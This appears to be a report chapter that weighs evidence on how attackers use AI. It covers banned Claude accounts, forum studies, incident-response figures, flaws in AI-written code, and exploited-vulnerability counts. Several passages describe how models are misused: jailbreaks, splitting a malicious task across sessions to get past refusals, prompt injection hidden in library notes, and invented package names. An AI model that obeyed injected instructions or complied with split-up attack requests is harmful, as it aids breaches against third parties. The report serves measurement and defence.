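A list of cases is much less useful for estimating how common such attacks are, because nobody knows what share of them investigators identify. Suppose investigators identify ten AI-run attacks one year and 30 the next. If those were 1% of all such attacks in the first year and, because of better methods, 5% in the second, the total fell from 1,000 to 600 even though the number of known cases tripled.

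Known cases could also understate how many attacks occur. Attackers who use stolen keys, or run models on their own machines, are harder to catch through an AI company's records, and Check Point Research expects that many of their operations will never be identified as AI-run. If more attackers take these precautions, known cases could fall while attacks increase.

Different firms may also describe the same attack under different names. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング*, or "Vibe hacking", describes two campaigns in which agents attacked government bodies and financial institutions in Latin America. The firm attributes the campaigns to separate groups with similar methods and takes this as a sign that the methods have spread widely. One of the campaigns may be the Mexican operation, so adding up the firms' reports could count it twice.

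Even a complete record of an attack doesn't show what the attacker would have done without AI. If someone uses an agent to break into a clinic through Mailroom, the logs may contain every command, but they don't show whether the same person would otherwise have given up, or bought an exploit and broken in a week later. AI may also account for only some of an attacker's breaches. If the operator in Mexico could have breached three agencies in the same seven weeks without an agent, AI would account for six of the nine breaches. The recovered records don't show whether that is the right number, because they cover only the weeks in which the operator had an agent.

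## How common AI use is among attackers

Nobody has a list of all attackers, so each attempt to measure how common AI use is among them starts with people who left traces in one particular place. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied accounts that the company had banned. Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre read what criminals write on forums. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives a figure based on reports about attackers that the security firm had tracked.

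| | Guru and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 832 banned accounts | 97,895 forum threads, 3,203 of them coded by hand | Threat reporting |
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | November 2022 to December 2025, with a later look at early 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| Main result | 67.3% used AI to write malware, 6.5% to move through a hacked network | Little disruption, with most benefits going to skilled users | 8% cited AI as part of the operation |
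| Main bias | Everyone in the sample used AI | No view of governments or closed gangs | AI counts only if somebody noticed it and wrote about it |

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned them for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts they had enough information to study. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

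Most of the activity was preparation. Claude was used to write malware by 560 accounts, and 64.7% of the sample used it to disguise code or files from security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one hacked machine to others on the same network. This last figure is the better guide to how many of these users had Claude's help during an actual intrusion, because people who need help with lateral movement have usually broken in already, while those who ask for malware may never use it.

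The catalogue has no entry for an agent that carries out several stages of an attack by itself, so the study does not show how many of the 832 accounts used such an agent. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used no more techniques (30) than many medium-risk accounts did, but it received the maximum risk score because of how its agents combined them.

None of these percentages measures the share of attackers who use AI, because the sample consists only of banned Claude accounts and so excludes attackers who don't use AI. Anthropic also doesn't know how many malicious accounts it missed. The number of people behind the 832 accounts is uncertain too, because one person can open a new account after each ban and a team can share one.

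Choosing well-documented accounts may have skewed the sample further. Someone who runs hundreds of commands through Claude Code leaves more to study than someone who asks a few questions in a chat, so heavy users are probably overrepresented. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their figures are shares of a selected sample, which can't show whether that number grew.

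### A rise in risk, or in detection

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and which interface the person used, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

In the first six months, 33.5% of accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The invented figures below show how it could have produced all of it, with no change in what attackers were doing:

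| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk malicious accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk malicious accounts that exist | 500 | 500 |
| Share of low-risk accounts caught | 20% | 20% |
| Share of higher-risk accounts caught | 20% | 51% |
| Accounts caught | 200 low, 100 higher | 200 low, 255 higher |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. Such a large improvement is possible. The company discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025, around the middle of the study period, and then had a strong reason to look harder for similar activity.

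The cut-off between low and medium risk could also make a small change look large. If many accounts scored just below it in the first half, an average increase of a few points would have moved many of them into the medium group.

There is some evidence that attackers' behaviour really changed. Between the two halves, use of Claude to list the accounts on a hacked system rose by 8.9%, and use of it to copy out data automatically rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, fell by 8.6%. This pattern would appear if attackers were using Claude later in their attacks, but also if the detection system had got better at spotting activity inside hacked networks.

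It looks less likely that the explanation is Anthropic recording more detail about each account. That should have raised the number of techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both halves.

### Whether the platform mattered

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. But Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk among people who used only the chat interface, those who used only coding agents, and those who used only the API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

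This is surprising because the risk score gives extra points for using an API or a coding agent. If the groups' totals were about equal, the chat users may have scored slightly higher on everything else. The comparison is weak, since only about 170 accounts did not use Claude Code, and a moderate difference is hard to detect in groups that small. It also compares people who chose different tools and had all done enough to be banned, so it doesn't show that an attacker would do equally well with a chatbot and an agent.

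Skill made little difference to the number of techniques people used. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be right, but the number of techniques a person tried with Claude doesn't show how many worked.

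### What criminals write on forums

Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million forum posts for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the threads that began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These threads include posts from people who tried AI and gave up, and from others who never thought it was useful.

Two researchers then coded 3,203 of these threads by hand. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to cover a range of topics. A language model had flagged the other 2,603 as apparently about vibe coding or using AI to hack. About 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, but Hughes and colleagues warn that studying only those threads would have been misleading. The model had flagged just 2.7% of all the threads, and the random samples showed that most talk of AI on the forums was about other things.

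Much of the AI discussion on the forums was about making money from spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a model built into it. None of the forums' AI-related topics drew more than 100 new threads in a month.

People who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary code. Beginners had more trouble because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell which part of the result was broken. Ready-made scripts that already worked were more useful to them. Chatbots advertised as free of safeguards didn't solve this problem. The apparent developers of one such product eventually conceded that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

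Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads from a second sample, which ran to July 10, 2026. They saw mass adoption of Claude for vibe coding from January onwards, at about the same time as in the legitimate software industry. The full sample had grown to 175,290 threads, so criminals were probably talking about AI much more, although the forum collection may also have expanded.

Although the tools were widely adopted, beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of them, and people with experience still benefited most. When forum users discussed agents, they mostly talked about automating dull administrative work and running bots. Some people announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

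### What the forums miss

Anyone can join these forums, so researchers can read them, but careful criminals may avoid them for the same reason. Government hackers don't ask for advice there, and closed gangs talk in private. Some discussion may have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The espionage group that used Claude Code probably wouldn't have appeared in this sample.

Attackers who succeed with AI have a reason to hide it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful new methods in the past soon led to a trade in tools, services and guides, and they found no such trade in agents for running attacks.

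That is a good argument for exploits and malware, which most criminals have to get from someone else, but it is weaker for coding agents, because anyone can subscribe to one directly. For example, when forum users in the study asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use mainstream AI companies' products, and no criminal market for such bots developed. But there was an active trade in AI accounts and ways around bans, which suggests that people wanted to buy access to the mainstream products.

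### What the 8% measures

Incident responders, the firms that victims call after a break-in, see actual attacks, including those by people who never post on a forum. Rapid7 is one such firm, but its 8% figure is easy to mistake for a share of the attacks it investigated. For example, SecurityWeek's summary of Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, gives it as a share of "tracked incidents".

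Rapid7's report describes the figure as the share of tracked reporting that cites AI as an "operational component". Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, also calls it a share of threat reporting and quotes Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, using nearly the same words.

A share of reports can differ greatly from a share of incidents, because one report may describe a single break-in while another covers a campaign with 900 victims. Several firms may also write about the same attacker, as they did after the breaches at South Korean banks. Attacks that involve AI attract more attention than ordinary ones, which would raise the figure, but investigators often can't tell that an attacker used AI, which would lower it. We don't know which effect is larger.

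The term "operational component" is also open to interpretation. Rapid7 contrasts an operational role with help in drafting, so a phishing email written by a chatbot presumably wouldn't count. Its examples of operational use are choosing the next technique, deciding which targets are worth the effort and recovering when a step fails. Malware that a model wrote before the attack is a less clear case. In every documented case, a person still chose the target and the objective.

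This helps explain how 8% and 67.3% can both be correct. If an attacker has Claude write malware and then uses it by hand, the attacker's account belongs among Anthropic's 560. A responder who later finds that malware on a victim's computer may see nothing unusual about it, in which case the incident report won't mention AI.

### Other responders

No other incident response firm appears to have published a share directly comparable with Rapid7's. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) says that attackers abused AI inside hacked networks, but that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and failures in how organisations ran their systems.

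Mandiant's test is stricter than Rapid7's because it concerns what caused the breach. If an intruder logged in with a stolen password and then used an agent to search the network, Rapid7 could count the agent as part of the operation, while Mandiant could reasonably say the password caused the breach.

The *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) from Beazley Security, the security arm of the insurer Beazley, describes an intrusion in the third quarter of 2026 in which AI agents carried out most of the attack. They tried several vulnerabilities until one let them in, made sure they could return, moved through the network and copied sensitive data. None of the techniques were new. Investigators recovered files the agents had used to keep notes on each stage and coordinate with one another, so, as in other cases, the attacker left unusually good evidence. Beazley Security expects such attacks to become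 more frequent, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they happen.

*Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that by December the security company Palo Alto Networks was linking agents to a growing workload for responders. Agents were only part of the explanation, as the headline indicates. A wave of serious vulnerabilities would keep responders busy even if no attackers used AI.

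Anthropic supplied Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* with 11 months of the data that became the 832-account study, so anyone who cites both for the same finding is counting the same accounts twice.

### Why attackers use less than agents can do

By late 2026, agents had solved RAND's challenges and taken over AISI's hardened test network. Operational use of AI seems low by comparison, appearing in about one report in 12.

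Timing explains part of the difference. Anthropic's records end in March 2026, a month before any model completed AISI's easier company network, and the forum sample ends two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Only Rapid7's figure covers any time since then, and reports often appear weeks or months after an attack. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* says that attackers' adoption of agentic AI lags behind the technology.

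Criminals may also need time to make a new tool profitable. Hughes and colleagues compare them to small start-ups that have no investors to cover their losses and face police trying to shut them down. Most experiments fail before they grow. Yet forum users took up Claude for ordinary coding about as soon as legitimate programmers did. The delay therefore seems to come more from building a profitable crime around agents than from getting access to them.

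All three sources also miss attackers who run open models privately, stay off the forums and leave no notes on a server. Governments are the most likely to manage this, since they can afford the hardware and staff.

Safeguards and bans have had some effect, particularly on beginners. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many switched to running open models on their own computers, but found these models slower and much less capable. Open models have improved since then, so this is probably less of a problem now. Skilled attackers have other ways around safeguards. Rapid7 describes attackers who split a malicious task across several sessions, because at least one AI company's models refused such requests less consistently when they were split up.

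Bans can't explain everything, though, because the people behind the 832 accounts had all used Claude for malicious work before Anthropic stopped them, and most used it for preparation rather than inside a victim's network.

Many attackers may not need an agent. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), 43.9% of the firm's 2025 incident response cases began with a valid account that had no second login step. An attacker who already has a working password doesn't need an agent to write an exploit to get in. Raj Samani, Rapid7's chief scientist, says that many other incidents still start with a known, unfixed weakness, and that attackers don't need sophistication in those cases.

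Such passwords are also easy to buy. Rapid7 examined 63 underground posts in the third quarter, and 41 of them offered access to somebody's network. Another 14 dealt with exploits, mostly for flaws that were already public.

But easy ways in, such as stolen credentials, may be getting less reliable. Beazley Security found that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 47% of its ransomware cases in the third quarter, down from 67% in the second, while the share that began with an exploited vulnerability doubled to 28%. These figures come from one firm over two quarters and include only cases where investigators could work out how the attacker got in. If the change lasts, attackers will have more reason to use agents that can find and exploit flaws.

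If attackers are still learning to use the models released in 2026, AI should appear in a growing share of incident responders' cases over the next few quarters, including attacks on poorly defended victims. If attackers don't need AI because simpler methods still work, its use should grow mainly against organisations that already block logins with stolen passwords. The "marked rise" that Britain's NCSC reported in November fits the first prediction better, but the NCSC did not say how well defended the victims were.

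## Flaws in AI-written code and attacks on coding agents

AI can lead to a break-in even if the attacker doesn't use it. A receptionist who builds an online appointment system with an agent may introduce a flaw that any criminal can find with an ordinary scanner. Attackers can also break in through a developer's agent.

### More code, and the flaws in it

The number of new flaws equals the number of lines of code that developers release multiplied by the flaw density, the average number of flaws per line. If developers release 30% more code, the density must fall by about 23%, to 1/1.3 of its old level, to keep the number of new flaws the same. If the density falls by only 10%, there are 17% more new flaws, even though the average line has fewer.

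The 30% figure comes from a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If all the extra activity reached users, the density of flaws would have to fall by up to 64% to keep the total number of flaws level. Much of it apparently never reaches users, and attackers can't exploit a program that nobody runs. Downloads didn't keep pace with the extra releases either, so many of the new programs may have few users. But releases are a crude measure of code, since one release can contain far more new code than another.

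AI writes about half of the code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). People would have written some of that code themselves, and that portion adds flaws only if its flaw density is higher than that of the human code it replaces.

### Comparing AI's code with people's

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, compares commits (saved changes to the code) made with and without agents. The researchers ran Semgrep, a pattern scanner, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Commits by people alone added 0.12 warnings per 1,000 lines, commits by people and agents together added 0.15, and vibe-coded commits added 0.47, almost four times the rate for people alone.

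These rates can be put into the calculation. Suppose a company used to release 100,000 lines a year, all written by people, and now releases 130,000:

| Who writes the code | Lines released | New flaws at the *SWE-chat* rates |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the increase | 100,000 | 12 |
| People | 130,000 | 16 |
| People and agents together | 130,000 | 20 |
| People, with one-fifth vibe-coded | 130,000 | 25 |
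| Vibe coding only | 130,000 | 61 |

Vibe coding a fifth of the code adds more flaws than having agents help with all of it. One explanation is that people catch mistakes when they take part in the work. Another is that people may choose vibe coding for web applications and quick prototypes, where a scanner would flag more problems anyway, since the researchers didn't assign tasks at random. Some of the warnings will be false alarms, and pattern scanners miss many logic flaws, so the true flaw densities could be higher or lower.

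The code review company CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of issues, so the ratio for security flaws may differ. *VibeGuard* also points out that code studies overlook mistakes in how a program is packaged. In a leak involving Claude Code, a packaging setting, not an error in the application's code, exposed material that should have stayed private.

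*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 public files whose developers had credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. It found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of them. Python files had flaws about twice as often as JavaScript files. The study is limited evidence that AI-written code is safe, because people had used AI for documentation in 39% of the files, which leaves less room for security mistakes, and there was no matching set of human-written files.

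The risk from AI-written code also depends on what the code is for. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) analysed changes to the top 1,000 GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. Developers used AI mostly for tests, documentation and routine code that connects other parts, and still wrote most of the core logic and security settings themselves. If they start using AI for that sensitive work too, it could cause more serious flaws even if it makes mistakes no more often.

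The same study found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, apparently because their developers had used the same models. This could make obscure software more attractive to attackers. A flaw in an appointment system that one clinic uses is hardly worth an attacker's time, but if a model has written the same flaw into 200 small systems, one exploit might work on many of them with little change.

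### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode, which sells tools for managing software security risks, gives models ordinary programming requests that don't mention security and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate was 55% in 2025 and 56% in July 2026. It rose to 62% in October, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol led with 73%.

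*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) explains that most of the improvement came from one kind of flaw. Models already avoided weak encryption about 87% of the time and SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command, about 83% of the time, and neither rate changed much. The rate for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from log injection, the remaining kind, in which a user's text creates false entries in a program's records. False log entries can hide an attack, but they rarely give an attacker access.

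The best models have improved less than the average. Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on a test with 80 tasks, and the highest result is now 73%. If the latest test was the same size, that gain is less than one task. Veracode nevertheless announced 73% as an improvement on a previous high of 68%, so it may have changed the test or left out the older result.

Between July and October, the share of tasks with a flaw fell from 44% to 38%, a reduction of 14%. Offsetting 30% more code would take a 23% reduction, so this smaller one would leave about 12% more flaws. This is only a rough guide, because Veracode picks tasks where these mistakes are likely and compares models with one another, not with human programmers. Agents can also test and correct their code before release. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a risky command that GitHub Copilot added to a popular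 networking program and that a later Copilot-assisted change removed.

### Tracing disclosed flaws back to AI

Nobody had kept a running count of disclosed flaws that came from AI-written code until a Georgia Tech laboratory, SSLab, started one in May 2025. It works backwards from each fix, as Vibe Security Radar explains:

1. The lab's software collects public security advisories, including CVE entries, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
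2. It compares the code before and after the fix to identify the faulty lines, then searches the project's history for the commit that added them.
3. It checks that earlier commit for traces of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix to learn what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-marked commit caused it.

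If Mailroom's code and history were public, its patch would lead back to the programmer's 2023 commit. That commit has no trace of an AI tool, so the flaw would not be counted.

The radar found six such CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's own dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 from May 2025 to March 24, 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. So about 22 date from May to December 2025, and the other 56 from January to March 2026.

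The total is surely too low. Many developers paste code from a chatbot, use a tool that leaves no trace, or delete the trace before publishing. The method can also trace a flaw only if it has a public fix, and the lab had one for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. That left about 11,200 flaws it could trace, almost none of them in commercial products with private code.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the radar, gives OpenClaw as an example of how it undercounts. OpenClaw is an assistant that connects language models to messaging apps and can run commands. It has had more than 300 security advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI are gone from its developers' commits, so the lab could confirm AI's role in only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates that the real total across all software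 is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 800 by late March. OpenClaw alone would suggest a factor of 15, but it is too unusual a project to support a general estimate.

OpenClaw may also explain part of the rise. It accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases the lab had confirmed by March 20, and for five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard four days later. The monthly count is so small that a few researchers looking closely at one popular new program can noticeably raise it.

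Growth in the use of AI would raise the count even if AI wrote safer code than people do. Developers started using AI coding tools in over 1.1 million public repositories (code projects) between 2024 and 2025, according to GitHub figures in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. AI-written code also accumulates. If developers add the same amount every month, there is six times as much after six months as after one, and researchers can find flaws in any of it. Disclosures of all kinds were also rising in 2026, partly because agents were searching old code. To learn whether AI's code was getting worse, the lab would need to divide its count by the amount of AI-written code in use, which nobody has measured.

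### Attacking the agent

An attacker who wants Mailroom's source code could target the agent of a developer who works on it. The simplest method is prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in the notes that come with a free library. Claude Code counters this by asking for approval before sensitive actions and running many commands in a sandbox, according to the security firm Expel. But Expel was also tracking 50 CVEs in Claude products, including one in Claude Code that allowed command execution and another that could leak data, both of which Anthropic has fixed.

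Models also generate names of software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made components that programs download from public registries. If a model tends to generate the same false name for many users, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. A developer might notice that the package is only a day old and has no other users, but an agent with permission to install packages may not check.

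In the biggest attacks that Google Threat Intelligence Group has linked to AI coding, the attackers took over real packages and didn't need invented package names. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that attacked the registries developers use for Python, JavaScript and container software. Its malware stole access tokens from the memory of machines that build software automatically. The group used the tokens to publish altered versions of packages that passed the usual automated trust checks. It also placed malicious files in the hidden folders where AI coding assistants keep a project's settings. These files were hard to spot because developers rarely inspect those folders and the assistants change them all the time. The group then collected logins for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

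Separately, GTIG found a server with software for sorting more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The server had been set up for agents to harvest credentials, so that operation probably involved AI on the attacker's side too. The number of victims is probably lower than 23,800, since some likely lost several secrets each.

Criminals were poisoning packages long before coding agents existed, so agents can't be the whole cause of these attacks. GTIG thinks AI assistants contributed by speeding up development, which probably left people less time to check the packages they used. Agents have also made developers' machines more rewarding to attack, since the machines now hold keys to AI services as well as passwords. One poisoned package can cause many breaches without exploiting a programming mistake, so these attacks may add many breaches but few exploited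 flaws.

### Flaws in AI software

Companies have also installed a lot of new software for running models and agents, much of it on servers that outsiders can reach. According to Markovic, GTIG counted 2,076 flaws in such software over the 20 months to August 2026, and more than 1,500 became public in 2026. The monthly average was therefore about four times as high in 2026 as in 2025. Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. These programs let users build a workflow from blocks, some of which run code. Attackers can misuse those blocks through hidden instructions or a specially made workflow file.

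Another 212 of the 2026 flaws were in software that serves models to users. Nearly a quarter of these came from two familiar mistakes: leaving an interface open without a login, and letting an outsider make the server send requests for them. The second mistake can let an attacker past a firewall, because the requests come from a trusted machine.

Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as AI software. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 6,086 AI-related CVEs, almost three times GTIG's total, but assigns only 363 of them to agentic AI. A few popular projects can also dominate the totals. According to *Vulnerability reports* from Kaspersky's Securelist, OpenClaw alone received more than 200 CVE numbers in the second quarter of 2026.

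GTIG's published figures don't include how many of the 2,076 flaws attackers have exploited. The closest substitute is a count of flaws in AI products that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 28, about one in 18 of all additions. Dividing 28 by GTIG's total wouldn't give a true exploitation rate, because the two organisations cover different periods and may not include the same products.

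Expel reports "exploitation evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs. It counts published demonstration code and predictions of future attacks as evidence, so the share that attackers have used is probably smaller. Expel reports exactly three such flaws for each of nine of the ten products it examines in detail, which looks more like a choice of how many to discuss than a full count.

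The evidence is better for ten of Garrity's 28 flaws, because VulnCheck saw attackers use them against real vulnerable machines that it runs as decoys. Intruders on Langflow servers installed cryptocurrency-mining software, tried to reach other machines and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. The two Langflow flaws they used were not in CISA's catalog, so anyone relying on that catalog alone would have missed these attacks.

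Even these confirmed attacks may not all add to the total number of attacks. Criminals were already breaking into poorly protected servers to mine cryptocurrency, and some of those who attack Langflow would otherwise have attacked something else. The theft of AI keys is more likely to be new, since few companies had such keys before they began using AI.

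## Exploited vulnerabilities since 2025: how many and how soon

Attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to counts by Google's GTIG that Markovic reports. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and exploitation remained rare, at about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Disclosures have since grown even faster. In late September, Greig reported that experts expected 96,000 new CVEs for 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

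### Which kinds of exploitation increased

Since the two periods differ in length, monthly rates are easier to compare. Exploited flaws rose from 10.6 a month to 17.6, an increase of about 67%. Mascellino gives GTIG's monthly averages for zero-days, and subtracting them from the totals leaves the n-days:

| | 2025, per month | January to August 2026, per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
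| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

On these figures, n-days account for 57% of the increase, which fits GTIG's view that they drove most of it. But Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, reports that GTIG's annual review found 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month. If we use 7.5 instead of rounding to eight, n-days account for only about half. GTIG also warns that its zero-day counts may change as investigators discover past incidents, and they have had less time to discover those from 2026.

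August raised the monthly zero-day average considerably, since GTIG recorded 22 zero-days that month and an average of about 9.4 in the other seven. The apparent importance of zero-days would rise sharply after another month like August and fall after a quiet autumn.

High-risk flaws account for the entire increase in the number of flaws exploited each month. GTIG rates a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it would directly harm the target's security and there are no major obstacles to doing so. It also expects such exploits to be reliable and usually to work on a wide scale. Attackers exploited 28 flaws with this rating in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 2.3 a month to 9.4. They exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods.

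Disclosures of high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The eight-month total was about 1,800, still only 3% of all disclosures. Attackers thus exploited roughly one in 24 high-risk flaws, compared with one in 900 of the rest. This difference may arise partly because analysts rate a flaw higher after seeing attackers use it.

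### Rates that look lower or higher than they are

Hinton reports that attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. These low counts are roughly what we would expect at GTIG's average rate, which would give about two exploited flaws in September and three in October. The October count dates from the day of the release, so it includes zero-days but no n-days, and it can only rise.

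VulnCheck's 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is almost six times GTIG's average for all flaws, mainly because VulnCheck has a much longer list of exploited flaws. It added nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

VulnCheck's own rate for all flaws was about the same, at 1.4% (500 exploited flaws against about 36,000 CVEs published in those six months). But many of the 500 were older flaws that attackers had only just started to use, whereas AI-found flaws are mostly recent. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, which is 0.6% of 36,000, but many AI-found flaws have been public for longer than that. The fair rate for comparison probably lies between 0.6% and 1.4%, so attackers may exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age.

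Few of the flaws found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing have entered these statistics. Only 126 of more than 23,000 reported findings had become published CVEs by the time of VulnCheck's report, and attackers had exploited one of them. Most of the other findings remain private, so we can't yet use them to estimate how often attackers exploit such flaws.

### When CISA's list started to grow

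CISA's KEV catalog shows a different growth rate from GTIG's. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that by the end of September, CVEs were up 105% on the same period of 2025, but additions to the catalog were up only 37%. Beazley Security compared the second quarter of 2026 with the first and found that new CVEs rose 36% and CISA's additions 10%, according to *Hackers 'Learn in Real Time' As Agentic AI Drives 36% Uptick* (Hemenway, 2026).

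Monthly counts from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) make it possible to see when the growth began:

| Flaws that CISA added | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 73 | 71 | −3% |
| April to June | 59 | 75 | +27% |
| July to September | 51 | 100 | +96% |
| October 1 to November 27 | 41 | 78 | +90% |
| Total | 224 | 324 | +45% |

Additions did not grow in the first quarter but have nearly doubled since July, so the percentage growth an analyst reports depends heavily on when they stopped counting. Cisco Talos (2026) found additions roughly in line with 2025 after the first quarter, and by midyear it put the growth at 13%. GTIG's series stops in August and misses most of the autumn.

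Part of the doubling comes from how few flaws CISA added in the second half of 2025, including only 10 between November 1 and 27. Even so, CISA added 100 in the third quarter of 2026, well above the 73 in the busiest quarter of 2025.

The numbers are so small that minor differences in counting matter. KBY Technologies' figures show an increase of 6% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Beazley found 10%. A difference of about three flaws would explain the gap.

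Disclosures grew faster than the catalog even after July. Beazley Security counted 36,962 CVEs in the third quarter, nearly 80% more than in the second, while CISA's additions rose by a third. Some of the growth in CVEs comes from better record-keeping, because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue numbers. The count now includes flaws that would have gone unnumbered a few years ago, even those that attackers were never likely to use. The faster growth in disclosures therefore doesn't by itself show that attackers can't keep up with the new flaws, and Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, warns against dividing one count by the other.

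CISA's list also gained entries for 123 vendors in 2026, up from 92 in the same part of 2025, according to KBY Technologies. KBY concluded that attackers were targeting a wider range of products, but these figures don't show a shift towards less popular software. A longer list would normally include more vendors, and the average number of new entries per vendor rose slightly, from 2.4 in 2025 to 2.6 in 2026.

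CISA marks 28 of the new entries as used in ransomware attacks, about the same as the 29 a year earlier. CISA may learn of ransomware use only after it lists a flaw, so the 2026 figure may be too low for now.

### Why the lists differ so much

Eight exploited flaws in OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use to keep patient records, are on VulnCheck's list, but CISA's catalog had none of them. VulnCheck disclosed a large group of OpenEMR flaws on November 8, 2026, and put vulnerable copies of the program online as decoys in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers exploited the eight flaws over the following weeks. Two of them had been disclosed earlier in the year.

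CISA accepts attacks on decoys as evidence, so a stricter evidence rule probably isn't the explanation. Cisco Talos describes CISA's catalog as centralised, conservative and naturally limited to what US federal agencies can see. VulnCheck's seven countries did not include the United States.

VulnCheck's list also misses some exploited flaws, because decoys can record attacks only on the software they run. Zero Day Clock found that decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors attacks on the internet, had recorded attacks on 45% of the exploited flaws in network devices, but on only 2% of those in operating systems and none in Apple's products. A list that depends on decoys can therefore grow just because someone installs more of them.

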